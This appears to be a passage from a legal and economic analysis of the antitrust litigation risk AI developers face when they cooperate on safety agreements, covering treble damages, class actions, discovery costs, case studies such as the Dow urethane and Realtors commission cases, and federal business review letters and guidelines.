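Claim reduction with treble damages helps D more than single damages under the current rule would. The reverse is true for A, the largest firm. If A were the last defendant and the others had settled for the same total, it would face $1.2 billion under treble damages with claim reduction but $700 million under single damages with the current rule. So a small AI developer considering a safety agreement with much larger ones has more to gain from claim reduction, while the larger ones have more to gain from ending trebling.

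The table exaggerates D's risk in one respect, because a small firm can try to settle early. But the threat of being the last defendant left determines how much it would pay to settle. Once the others have settled, D would rationally pay up to $165 million to avoid a trial it has a 95 per cent chance of winning. That is more than the total harm to its own customers. Under claim reduction it would pay at most $45 million.

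### Dow pays for the urethane makers

The urethane case against Dow Chemical followed this pattern. Industrial buyers of urethane chemicals, which go into mattress foam, insulation and footwear, sued five groups of manufacturers for fixing prices between 1999 and 2003. By the trial in early 2013, Dow was the only defendant left. Dow's *Response to Comment Letter dated May 2, 2014* (2014), a letter to the federal securities regulator, lists what the others paid the class of buyers. Bayer paid $55.3 million, BASF $51 million and Huntsman $33 million. Lyondell, which had gone bankrupt, paid only $35,000 towards notifying the buyers.

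The figures in the Tenth Circuit's *In re Urethane Antitrust Litigation* (2014), which upheld the result, show the arithmetic:

- The jury found that the class had lost $400,049,039.
- Trebling raised this to $1,200,147,117.
- The court subtracted the $139.3 million in settlements and entered judgment against Dow for $1,060,847,117.

If the court had subtracted the settlements before trebling the damages, the judgment would have been about $782 million. Lyondell's settlement brought in no money, so Dow remained liable for Lyondell's entire share of the harm.

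A firm can badly misjudge its chance of losing. Dow did not specifically mention the case in the annual report it filed on 15 February 2013, because it considered a material loss a remote possibility. The jury found against Dow five days later. A company in the middle of a trial has reason to sound confident, but Dow also had some grounds for confidence, since the Justice Department had investigated the same conduct and closed the matter in 2007 without charges.

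Dow asked the Supreme Court to review the case but settled in February 2016 for $835 million, six times what all the other defendants had paid the class. Dow (2016) explained that recent events at the Court, meaning the death of Justice Antonin Scalia, had made a good outcome for business less likely. Scalia had written two of the rulings Dow relied on. Dow then paid another $400 million to large buyers who had left the class and sued separately. The note *Commitments and Contingent Liabilities* in its 2016 annual report gives the automatic trebling of any verdict as one reason. Dow has always denied taking part in a conspiracy.

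This case shows how much the last remaining defendant can owe, but it is poor evidence that the rules deter firms from lawful cooperation. It concerned an alleged secret cartel, and the appeals court held that the jury had enough evidence to find one.

### The Realtors' open rule

The rule behind the 2023 verdict against the National Association of Realtors, the trade association for American estate agents, is closer to a safety agreement because it was public. The Eighth Circuit's *Burnett v. National Association of Realtors* (2026) describes how it worked. Agents list homes on shared local databases, most of which are affiliated with the association. From 1996, a seller's broker who wanted to use an affiliated database had to offer a commission to the buyer's broker. Sellers typically paid 5 to 6 per cent of the price in commission, which the two brokers split roughly evenly.

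Home sellers in Missouri sued the association and four large brokerage companies in April 2019. They argued that the rule stopped brokers from competing on price, because buyers had no reason to bargain over a fee the seller paid. Two of the companies, RE/MAX and Anywhere, settled for around $130 million together in the weeks before the trial (RISMedia 2023). The jury took less than three hours to find against the association, HomeServices of America and Keller Williams, and set damages at $1.785 billion. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer told Reuters at the time that trebling would raise this to more than $5.3 billion (Scarcella). With the two settlements deducted, each of the three remaining defendants would have been liable for the full balance of about $5.2 billion.

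The association was liable for the rule it wrote, even though it doesn't broker homes and its members earned the commissions. A trade association that organises cooperation among its members can therefore owe three times the harm from all their business.

None of the three defendants paid a trebled judgment. While their challenges to the verdict were pending, the association agreed to pay $418 million and abolish the rule, and HomeServices agreed to pay $250 million. In *Burnett v. National Association of Realtors* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri accepted that the two could not have paid the full judgment. The association's payment was about 8 per cent of what it faced. Real Estate News' *Appeals court upholds settlements in Sitzer/Burnett* (2026) puts the total for the five original defendants at more than $876 million.

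That total isn't comparable to the jury's single-damages figure, though it is about half as large. The jury's award covered sellers who had used a few databases in and around Missouri, while the settlements ended claims by nearly everyone in the country who had sold a listed home over about a decade.

The costs also spread beyond the firms in the original case. Within minutes of the verdict, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a nationwide suit against more brokerages. Other companies joined the association's settlement, and payments required from those with large sales brought the fund above $1 billion. In September 2026 the appeals court upheld another $110.6 million of settlements in related cases, according to Law360's *8th Circ. Backs $110M Deal for NAR Broker Fees Suit* (2026).

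A lawyer advising an AI industry body could learn from this case that a rule is not safe just because it is public and long-standing. The association had published its rule and applied it for 23 years before the Missouri sellers sued. The lawyer could also note that the case grew from a single-state class to a national settlement within a few months, and that no appeals court decided whether the verdict was right. The Eighth Circuit reviewed only the settlement, because the defendants could not afford to wait for a ruling on the verdict.

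But the Realtors' rule concerned commissions, which the members who followed it earned. A shared test for dangerous capabilities doesn't concern prices and mostly adds to members' costs, so it is more like a compulsory standard that keeps products off the market.

The case is also some evidence against the chilling hypothesis, because treble damages and joint liability applied throughout the life of the rule and did not deter the association or the country's largest brokerages from following it. Their private gain outweighed the risk, which is less likely when firms cooperate on safety.

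### Does the harsh rule deter better?

The standard economic defence of the present law is *Contribution Among Antitrust Defendants* (1980), by Frank Easterbrook, William Landes and Richard Posner. They argue that banning contribution deters violations at least as well as allowing it, and costs less to run because courts do not have to divide the blame.

Suppose four equal firms face a trebled claim of $3 billion. If the plaintiffs collect everything from one firm, and each is equally likely to be the target, each would pay $750 million on average. With contribution, each would pay $750 million for certain. A firm that cares only about its average result is deterred equally in both cases, but one that dislikes risk will be more reluctant to join without contribution. Opponents of contribution in *Texas Industries* made the same point when they compared a conspirator's position to Russian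 roulette.

More deterrence is desirable for price-fixing cartels. But a firm considering a lawful agreement faces the same risk whenever a court might wrongly condemn the agreement, and in that case the extra deterrence is harmful.

The calculation also depends on the firms being equal. If the plaintiffs picked a target at random among A, B, C and D, each would again expect to pay $750 million. But D's own trebled harm is $300 million and A's is $1.2 billion, so the rule would deter the small firm too much and the large one too little. Real plaintiffs have reason to pursue whichever firm can pay, which puts more of the risk on rich companies, whatever their share of the harm.

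In *Contribution and Claim Reduction Among Antitrust Defendants* (1981), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell compared three rules: no contribution, contribution, and claim reduction. They considered both the risk a firm bears and the amount it pays on average. Contribution lets firms that lose at trial share the judgment among themselves. But if they could also demand money from a firm that had settled, settling would not end that firm's liability, and few firms would want to settle. Claim reduction avoids this by subtracting the settling firm's share of the damages from the plaintiffs' claim against the remaining defendants.

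The present rule also helps against secret cartels because a race to settle can produce evidence. Lyondell had no money to offer the urethane buyers, but it agreed to cooperate with them against the remaining defendants. This benefit is much smaller for an agreement that competitors have announced publicly, since the plaintiffs already know who joined and what they promised.

### Ways to limit a firm's share

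The Antitrust Modernization Commission wanted to keep treble damages, but in 2007 it recommended that Congress change this part of the law by adopting claim reduction and letting defendants who do not settle claim contribution from one another. A court would reduce the claim by the settling firms' allocated share of the harm or by the amount they paid, whichever was greater. In the four-firm example, D would face $300 million. If A had paid more than its share, the claim against the remaining firms would fall by the full amount A paid. Plaintiffs could still collect the whole remaining judgment from any defendant that had not settled.

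The proposal would have tied a firm's potential liability more closely to the harm it caused, without making any illegal agreement legal.

Defendants can get some of the same protection by contract. In a *judgment-sharing agreement*, they promise to divide any award by a fixed formula, usually based on market share. Many of these agreements also require any member that settles to get the plaintiffs to reduce their claim against the others by that member's share. Plaintiffs object that such terms make settlement harder, but courts have generally enforced them.

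Firms usually sign these contracts after they have been sued, when each knows roughly what it faces. By then, the firm with the best chance of a cheap early settlement has little reason to join. AI developers could instead sign one together with the safety agreement, but a plaintiff might then present the contract to a jury as a sign that they expected to lose. A contract also gives little protection if a co-signer goes bankrupt, which could be a problem for a small developer whose co-signers depend on continued investment.

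A firm can limit its liability by withdrawing from the conspiracy. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that a member can do this by acting against the conspiracy's aims and communicating this in a way that is likely to reach the other members. Quietly ceasing to take part is usually not enough. Withdrawal ends the firm's responsibility for later harm and starts the four-year period for suing it, but the firm remains jointly liable for all the harm that occurred while it was a member. If D withdrew and half of the $1 billion of harm came afterwards, the trebled claim against it would start at $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion.

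A developer can easily prove that it has left a public agreement, since a press release would be enough. A clause that lets any developer leave at once would therefore limit each developer's legal risk. The clause would do little harm to an information-sharing agreement, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a pause agreement, because each developer stops only on the understanding that its rivals cannot start again whenever they like.

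## What do class actions and discovery cost a firm that would win?

Claim reduction and an early exit limit what a firm pays if it loses, but it has to pay for its defence even if it wins. The firm in the earlier example expected its defence to cost $30 million. The cost depends largely on how many people's claims the suit combines and how early a judge is willing to end it.

### How small claims become one large one

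If an agreement among AI developers adds $2 a month to the price of a $20 subscription, each subscriber loses $24 a year and could recover $72 after trebling. Hardly anybody would start a federal lawsuit for that amount. But a class action allows one subscriber to sue for all of them, and with 10 million subscribers the trebled claim is worth $720 million a year.

A judgment normally binds only the people who took part in the lawsuit. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes an exception for class actions. Collins's (2026) Georgetown law lecture slides, *Antitrust Class Actions*, list the conditions. The class must be too large for everyone to join the suit, its members must share a common question, and the plaintiffs who sue for the rest must have typical claims and represent the others adequately. In a suit for damages, the judge must also find that the common questions outweigh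 the individual ones and that a class action is the best way to resolve the dispute.

A judge who finds that a case meets these conditions certifies the class. Class members then remain in it unless they opt out, and the result binds them whether they win or lose. If a developer beat a certified class at trial, those members therefore could not sue it again over the same claims.

Law firms almost always pay for antitrust class actions themselves and take a share of any recovery. Collins infers that they look for cases that are simple to prove, easy to value and very large. Nearly all antitrust class actions therefore allege per se violations, usually price fixing. The lawyers rarely challenge conduct that falls under the rule of reason, or agreements that cover only part of an industry. On this account, an exchange of safety test results is a poor target compared with a pause agreement among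 the leading developers, which covers most of the industry and limits output on its face.

Federal law also restricts who can be in the class. In *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), the State of Illinois sued makers of concrete block for price fixing. The makers had sold the block to masonry contractors, who worked for general contractors, who put up buildings for the state. The U.S. Supreme Court held that only direct purchasers, here the masonry contractors, could recover damages under federal law. The Court wanted to keep defendants from paying twice for the same overcharge, and to spare judges from working out how much of it each middleman had passed on. The direct purchaser can claim the whole overcharge even if its own customers bore it.

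So a company that pays an AI developer for access to a model could sue under federal law, but people who use that company's app could sue only under state law, in the many states that let indirect purchasers do so. Classes of direct purchasers received $39.1 billion of the $51.8 billion in federal antitrust class settlements from 2009 to 2025, and classes of indirect purchasers received $10.8 billion, according to *2025 Antitrust Annual Report* (Davis and Clark, 2026).

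### Does certification force firms to settle weak claims?

In 1973 the appeals judge Henry Friendly called the settlements that class actions extract from defendants "blackmail settlements". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later argued in a Supreme Court brief, quoted in Schwartz's *The Cost of Suing Business* (2016), that a cautious defendant with a 90 per cent chance of defeating a $100 million class action is still better off paying $9.9 million to settle.

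The arithmetic is right, but it also holds for a defendant that doesn't mind risk, because its average loss at trial would be $10 million. It shows only that defendants pay something to settle weak claims as well as strong ones. A class action adds claims that nobody would have filed alone and decides all the claims at one trial. If a hundred buyers each sued separately for $1 million, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of winning, the firm would lose about $10 million in total, give or take $3 million. In a single class trial, it would have a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 million. A cautious board might pay much more than $10 million to avoid that risk.

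Judges grant most motions to certify a class. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), a podcast from a law firm that defends companies, reports that judges granted 17 of 22 antitrust motions in 2025 (77 per cent) and 15 of 22 in 2024 (68 per cent). Claims Journal (2026), citing the same firm's annual review, reports a rate of 68 per cent for class actions of every kind in 2025. There are so few antitrust motions a year that the difference between 68 and 77 per cent is two rulings.

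Since 1998, Rule 23(f) has let the losing side ask an appeals court to review a class certification decision immediately, without waiting for the case to end. Companies lobbied for the rule because certification put pressure on them to settle. Klonoff (2025), in *Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23(f)*, studied petitions filed from 2020 to 2023 in class actions of all kinds. Appeals courts agreed to hear 24 per cent of them and reversed the lower court in 68 per cent of the appeals they decided.

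For a defendant, the odds are worse than the second figure suggests, because courts refuse to hear most petitions. Excluding pending or withdrawn appeals, 41 of 334 defendants' petitions, or about one in eight, undid a certification. A very rich company may also find it hard to argue that certification forces it to settle. The Sixth Circuit refused to hear an appeal from a hospital chain that made this argument, because the chain faced liability in the hundreds of millions of dollars but had annual revenue in the billions. An appeal also does not pause the case unless a judge orders it, so the legal bills continue.

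Most certified class actions settle. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, cites a finding by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, that nearly 90 per cent did so. Most lawsuits that survive the early stages settle, including strong ones, so critics of class actions are wrong to treat such figures as proof that defendants were pressured. Schwartz found that class actions settle and go to trial at rates comparable to those of other suits, and that defendants do not generally settle soon after certification. If they were settling to avoid the remaining costs, one would expect them to settle early. The timing is weaker evidence in antitrust cases, where the parties may have finished much of the expensive work before the judge rules on the class.

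Silver (2003), in *We're Scared to Death*, found that judges and scholars had confused four different versions, some of them incompatible, of the charge that class actions blackmail defendants into settling. Silver rejected all four. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform followed 148 class actions of various kinds and concluded that those that get past certification almost always settle, whatever their merits. But only 28 per cent of the 148 ended in a class settlement. Courts dismissed 27 per cent on the merits, and 30 per cent ended when the plaintiff dropped the case or settled individually.

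Davis and Clark's figures are the best available for antitrust. In 2025, courts gave final approval to settlements in 39 antitrust class actions, and defendants won 11. The settlements totalled $6.7 billion, of which $2.8 billion came from one case by health care providers against the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. The mean settlement was $58 million and the median $6 million. Final approval came an average of 5.7 years after filing.

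Duane Morris gives a far larger total for 2025, $46 billion for the ten biggest antitrust settlements alone. That total presumably includes settlements that companies have announced but courts have not finally approved, and the estimated value of companies' promises to change their conduct.

A firm facing a $30 million defence would save money by settling for the median $6 million even if it were certain to win, so many of these settlements could have been paid just to end the case. But a settlement of that size pays the plaintiffs' lawyers poorly. At the median rates Davis and Clark report for settlements under $10 million, they would receive about $1.8 million in fees after years of unpaid work, unless other defendants in the same case paid more. The settlement data fit both the blackmail theory and the simpler explanation that most of the claims were small.

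### What the firm's own files cost

Discovery accounts for much of the expense. Each side normally pays to search its own files, so subscribers with a few receipts can impose large costs on a company with thousands of employees while spending little themselves. The main question in a price-fixing case is whether the rivals agreed, but a developer defending a safety agreement under the rule of reason has much more to prove or disprove.

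The two sides first argue over the market in which to measure harm, which might be chatbots, models sold to businesses, or a narrower category such as coding tools. Economists on both sides will want years of prices, sales and customer records to work out who competes with whom. If the plaintiffs show harm, the developer must show that the agreement also helps competition, and its internal messages about why it signed become evidence. The plaintiffs will then look for a less restrictive agreement that would have worked as well, so every rejected draft becomes relevant. The developer can usually withhold conversations with lawyers about legal advice, but not conversations among engineers.

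Documents produced in discovery can lead to further suits. Suppose an engineer wrote that a model had failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The message would help the developer explain why it agreed to a delay, but it would also help a person who later sued over harm the model caused, or a shareholder who believed the company had hidden the problem. A judge can order the parties to keep documents confidential, but trial exhibits usually become public, and other plaintiffs can ask for the same files. Schwartz counts the exposure of misconduct among the benefits of lawsuits, and notes that companies learn about their own behaviour from them. The prospect of exposure could also discourage a developer from discussing risk frankly with its rivals, though this is an inference from incentives and not a documented effect.

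Nobody has good figures on what defendants spend. Schwartz found very little reliable data on the costs of modern civil litigation, although some evidence suggested that businesses spend more on suing one another than on class actions. For antitrust, Davis and Clark measured only the plaintiffs' side. In cases that settled between 2009 and 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers received about $12.1 billion in fees and $1.3 billion for expenses. In settlements of $100 million to $249 million, the median share for expenses was 2 per cent, or $2 million to $5 million. The overall share for expenses has risen from 2 to 3 per cent, perhaps because litigation has become more expensive. Defendants probably spend considerably more, since they have most of the documents. The $30 million in the earlier example is an assumption.

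### How early can a judge end the case?

Discovery costs were a large part of the Supreme Court's reasoning when it threw out the subscribers' suit against the telephone companies in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). The proposed class included at least 90 per cent of subscribers to local telephone or high-speed internet service in the continental United States. The alleged conspiracy had lasted seven years, and the defendants were among the country's largest companies. The Court cited a 1999 memorandum in which the chair of the committee on federal civil procedure put discovery at as much as 90 per cent of litigation costs when the parties use it actively. It feared that the expense would "push cost-conscious defendants to settle even anemic cases".

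The Court responded by requiring judges to examine the claim before discovery begins. A complaint must now contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, though not necessarily probable. Parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that trial judges could control costs by managing discovery strictly, without shutting out plaintiffs who had not yet seen the defendants' files. The majority thought that judges had had only modest success in controlling costs this way. Schwartz faults the Court for adopting the Chamber's account of class actions without evidence that it was true.

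The pleading stage matters a great deal to a firm that would win. Of the 158 antitrust class actions that Davis and Clark record as wins for the defendants, two-thirds ended on the pleadings, before either side had presented evidence.

| How the defendants won | Cases, 2009–2025 | Average years to the ruling | Average years including appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the pleadings | 106 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
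| Summary judgment (a ruling on the written evidence, without a trial) | 40 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Ruling by the judge during trial | 3 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Trial | 9 | 8.1 | 9.0 |

But *Twombly* gives little help to firms that announce their agreement, because a plaintiff can attach the press release to the complaint to show that the agreement exists. The plaintiff still has to allege facts that make harm to competition plausible, unless the judge accepts that the per se rule may apply. That requirement is a real obstacle to a suit over an exchange of test results, but the terms of a pause agreement come close to meeting it by themselves. Developers that paused without any agreement, each watching the others, would get the full benefit of *Twombly*.

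Suppose a suit costs $3 million to defeat on the pleadings and $30 million to defeat later. A firm that is certain to win eventually, and has a two-in-three chance of early dismissal, expects to spend $12 million. With no chance of early dismissal, it expects to spend $30 million. If there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody sues, the expected defence cost of signing the agreement rises from $3.6 million to $9 million. Openness reduces the need to multiply damages, but by making early dismissal less likely it also makes a weak suit more expensive to defend.

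### The case that good agreements are safe

The American Antitrust Institute disputes most of this picture. It argues that customers have no reason to sue over useful cooperation. The remaining possible plaintiffs are rivals that lose sales and suppliers whose products the partners need less. The Institute says neither group can get past the first motions, because their loss is not an *antitrust injury*.

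The term "antitrust injury" comes from *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment, had taken over bowling centres that could not pay their debts to it. Competing centres sued over the customers they would have gained if the failing ones had closed. The Supreme Court held that they could not recover damages even if the takeovers were illegal, because their loss came from increased competition. A plaintiff's loss must come from whatever makes the conduct unlawful.

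A small AI developer outside a test-sharing group might lose customers because the members' models had become more reliable. A contractor might lose work because the members pooled their testing tools. If either sued, the court should dismiss the case under *Brunswick* before the group had to pay for discovery.

The Institute adds that companies cooperate everywhere in the United States and enforcers rarely challenge them. In May 2026 it asked the federal agencies to drop an unsupported suggestion in their 2000 guidelines that antitrust enforcement may deter useful collaborations. It also argued that a well-advised wrongdoer would choose a secret cartel over a written contract, so few public agreements are harmful, although some do conceal price fixing. Lawsuits are not very common either. Stuard, Ostoyich and colleagues (2026), in *Antitrust Litigation Report*, counted about 664 federal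 antitrust cases of all kinds filed in 2025, down from 790 the year before. The many existing collaborations don't show how many others firms abandoned, but they do rule out the idea that lawyers routinely veto them.

Defendants also win nearly every rule-of-reason case that a judge decides. Carrier (2009), in *The Rule of Reason*, searched for every federal case between February 1999 and May 2009 that used the phrase, read 738 of them and found 222 that ended in a final ruling under the test. In 215, the plaintiff failed at the first step, proving harm to competition. Defendants won 221 of the 222, including every case brought by a private plaintiff. The federal government won the other, a challenge to rules that kept Visa and Mastercard's member banks from issuing rival cards.

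Carrier had found that 84 per cent of cases from 1977 to 1999 failed at the first step, so plaintiffs' chances had since become worse. *Rule or Reason?*, by Carrier and Lemley, found that courts weighed harms against benefits in only 26 of 897 cases between 1977 and early 2021. The Supreme Court cited this research in *Alston*, a rare win for private plaintiffs, according to Rutgers, where Carrier teaches. The Court also warned there that wrongly condemning legitimate arrangements discourages the conduct antitrust law is meant to protect. Defendants win so often partly because some judges share this worry.

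These numbers are reassuring for a firm willing to fight to the end, but they cover only cases that reached a final ruling by a judge. Carrier left out rulings that denied a defendant's motion to end the case, and cases that juries decided without a reported opinion. If a developer lost its motion for summary judgment and then paid $50 million to avoid a trial, the count would not include the case. The statistics are therefore consistent with defendants winning almost everything, but also with defendants paying to settle every case they might lose.

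Large AI developers would also lack one of the usual defences. In 98 of the 215 cases that failed at the first step, the judge relied wholly or partly on the defendant's lack of market power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could hardly make that argument about a safety agreement that included all three. Plaintiffs can also prove harm directly, without proving market power, by showing that prices rose or output fell, and a pause agreement would give them much of that proof.

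### Suits by customers

The Institute's argument about injury does not apply to customers who claim they paid more or received less because of the agreement. That is the loss antitrust law is meant to prevent, and a judge ruling on the pleadings must assume the facts in the complaint are true. The court considers whether the agreement was beneficial only after discovery. Customers could not allege such a loss from an exchange of test results, but they could from a pause agreement, and they might from a joint standard that raised costs or kept a product off the market.

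A class would still be harder to build around delay than around price fixing, where everyone who bought the product paid the inflated price. Some subscribers would never have used the new model, and others might prefer a later but safer one. The American Antitrust Institute's *Class Action Issues Update Spring 2026* (2026) describes a lasting split among appeals courts over classes that include uninjured people, which the Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to resolve. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, held in *Healy v. Milliman* that unnamed class members must offer evidence of injury at summary judgment. That requirement helps a developer, but summary judgment usually comes after years of discovery.

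Arbitration clauses may keep many ordinary subscribers out of court, although consumers did sue several developers in 2026. A large business customer can sue without a class. If a delay cost it $50 million, its trebled claim would be worth $150 million, enough to pay for its own economists and lawyers. If it had opted out of a class, the developers would still face its suit after defeating the class.

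## Why does federal approval not end the risk?

A developer that fears lawsuits can ask the federal antitrust agencies to review a proposed agreement before signing it. If the agencies reply that they do not intend to sue, its lawyers can show that reply to the board. But customers and state attorneys general can still sue, and the agencies can change their minds.

### What the agencies can offer

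In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Anyone unsure whether a plan is legal under the antitrust laws may ask for one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* Applicants write to the head of the Antitrust Division and must disclose the whole plan before they carry it out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the Division may state its intentions, decline to answer, or take any other position it thinks appropriate. A letter covers only the firms that joined in the request, so a developer that entered a safety agreement later would need its own. The Division publishes the request and its reply, except for confidential commercial information.

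The FTC gives advisory opinions, with the commissioners answering novel or important questions and their staff answering the rest. If the commissioners later withdraw their own opinion, they will not act against a firm that relied on it in good faith, provided the firm had disclosed all the relevant facts and stops the conduct promptly. The FTC makes no such promise for staff opinions.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), which describes the programme in the past tense, says the Division generally took three to six months to reply. The firm counts more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, but fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019. The Division could be generous, stating in 2013 that it had "no present intention" of challenging a joint venture that would leave a Connecticut airport with a single provider of flight support services.

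The agencies were much faster during the pandemic. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On 4 April the Division told five distributors of medical supplies that it would not challenge their joint effort to get protective equipment to hospitals. In July it gave a similar answer to six drug companies that wanted to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. It issued nine letters that year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* page from December 2020 lists a second expedited procedure, for hurricanes.

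So the agencies could probably review an exchange of safety test results within weeks if they wanted to. A pause agreement is a harder request because it holds products back, whereas the pandemic applicants were trying to get more goods to patients.

The agencies' present leaders have not been encouraging either. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, and the administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). On narrower safety work, a senior American official said that enforcers need to hear more before deciding whether it is a problem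 (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). One way to tell them more is to request a business review letter.

### Who can still sue after a favourable letter?

A business review letter from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division states what the Division intends on the day the letter is issued, and the regulation leaves the Division "completely free" to bring a case afterwards. In practice, the Division has been reliable on criminal prosecution, the gravest risk. In an explanation of the review procedure archived in 2008, the Department wrote that it had never later prosecuted a firm that had received such an assurance after full disclosure.

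Civil enforcement can change with the administration. In November 2020 the Justice Department settled a case with the National Association of Realtors and told the association by letter that it had closed its investigation of the association's commission rule. In July 2021, under a new president, the department withdrew from the settlement and reopened the investigation. A federal appeals court allowed this in 2024, reasoning that closing an investigation is not a promise never to reopen it. A business review letter is a different kind of document, but it also makes no promise about the future.

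The FTC used to be somewhat insulated from changes of administration. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department. A single election could now reverse policy at both agencies.

The Clayton Act lets private plaintiffs sue whatever the agencies think, and an official's approval is no defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that government officials had known of their buying programme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval by officials would not have given the companies immunity, because only Congress could grant it. Congress has since limited private claims in a few statutes, but a business review letter does not limit them. Dow had no letter, but the Justice Department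 had closed its urethane investigation without charges, and Dow still paid $1.235 billion.

A letter can still make a suit less likely. A judge may find the Division's reasoning persuasive, and a lawyer who is paid only for winning may prefer another case. In the earlier example, a firm faced a 30 per cent chance of a suit, a 5 per cent chance of losing it and an expected cost of $31.5 million. If a letter lowered these chances to 20 and 3 per cent, the expected cost would fall to

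0.2 × ($30 million + 0.03 × $1.5 billion) = $15 million.

A firm that stood to gain $20 million would now sign. Nobody has measured how much a letter lowers the odds, so the size of this effect is a guess.

Asking for approval is also risky. If the Division declines, the firms will probably have to abandon the agreement, since a plaintiff could point out that they had been warned. Firms with legally doubtful plans therefore have reason not to ask, although they most need an answer.

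### The guidelines of 2000 and their safety zones

Guidelines cost a firm nothing to consult and do not single it out. In April 2000 the agencies published the Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), which described how they would analyze such agreements. The guidelines contained two *safety zones*, within which the agencies would not bring a challenge "absent extraordinary circumstances":

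- A collaboration was in the general zone if the participants and their joint venture together held no more than 20 per cent of every market it might affect. Two firms with 6 per cent each and a venture with 3 per cent were inside, at 15 per cent. A third firm with 6 per cent would have pushed them out, at 21.
- A research collaboration was in the second zone if at least three other independent research efforts had the resources and the incentive to do closely comparable work.

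Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se, and neither bound the agencies or anyone else. The U.S. Department of Justice explained in a submission on safety zones that enforcers may still challenge conduct that falls inside one.

The leading AI developers would have gained little from either zone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together surely hold more than 20 per cent of any market in which they all compete. The research zone would have covered them only if three other developers counted as close substitutes, and an agreement that includes more of the leading developers leaves fewer outside it. The guidelines also did not address the possible harm from standard setting, so they offered little help with a common test for dangerous capabilities.

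One of the guidelines' examples is discouraging for pause agreements. In it, two of the only three makers of car carburettors agree that one will design and produce them for even-numbered model years and the other for odd-numbered years. They would save design and retooling costs, but the agencies thought the agreement was probably illegal per se, because the firms combined no production and only agreed who would not produce. AI developers that only promise to stop are in a similar position. Developers that ran a joint testing laboratory would have a better argument, since the guidelines applied the rule of reason only to limits reasonably necessary to a genuine pooling of work.

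### Withdrawal and the search for a replacement

On 11 December 2024, weeks before a change of administration, the agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. The FTC voted three to two for withdrawal, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). In *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies objected that the guidelines predated important court decisions, ignored technologies such as artificial intelligence, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. They told businesses to consult the statutes and case law instead.

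The agencies kept an earlier policy statement on cybersecurity, under which properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns. A developer that warns its rivals about an attack on its systems can probably rely on this statement. It is less suited to a report that a model deceived its testers, though the same reasoning applies, since that information is also technical and valuable for protection.

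On 23 February 2026, the agencies, under new leadership, opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, asking which topics, technologies and legal developments it should cover (U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*). Ferguson, an FTC commissioner at the time of the withdrawal, attributed it to "spite and resentment". The agencies later moved the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May (U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026)). They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in November antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

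Firms had written guidance for 24 years and then lost it within a day, which is a reason not to base a long-term agreement on guidelines. The loss matters less in court, where the guidelines were never decisive.

### What did commenters ask for?

Business-friendly commenters mostly wanted the safety zones back. CCIA, a trade body for technology companies, argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) that firms had lacked meaningful certainty since the withdrawal. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, called the old research zone too narrow and static. ITIF, another think tank, proposed in *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that research ventures be presumed lawful unless they come close to a monopoly or duopoly.

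ITIF also wanted to revive an older safety zone for information exchanges, which the agencies had withdrawn in 2023. The zone required a third party to collect the data, the data to be more than three months old, and at least five firms to contribute to each statistic, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. These conditions suit surveys of prices and wages but would work badly for reports of AI accidents, because rivals need to know quickly what went wrong and in which model.

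The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that wants a general safe harbour of 20 per cent and one of 25 per cent for research, made the most direct argument about AI safety. ICLE (2026) argued that the harm from legal uncertainty lies in the collaborations it prevents. It quoted Anthropic's statement that more clarity "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". It also cited an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' answers. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share.

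This is some evidence that uncertainty narrows cooperation, but the companies have an interest in saying so because they are asking for legal protection. They also shared information despite their doubts, though each had a strong private reason to take the risk, since it wanted to protect its own products.

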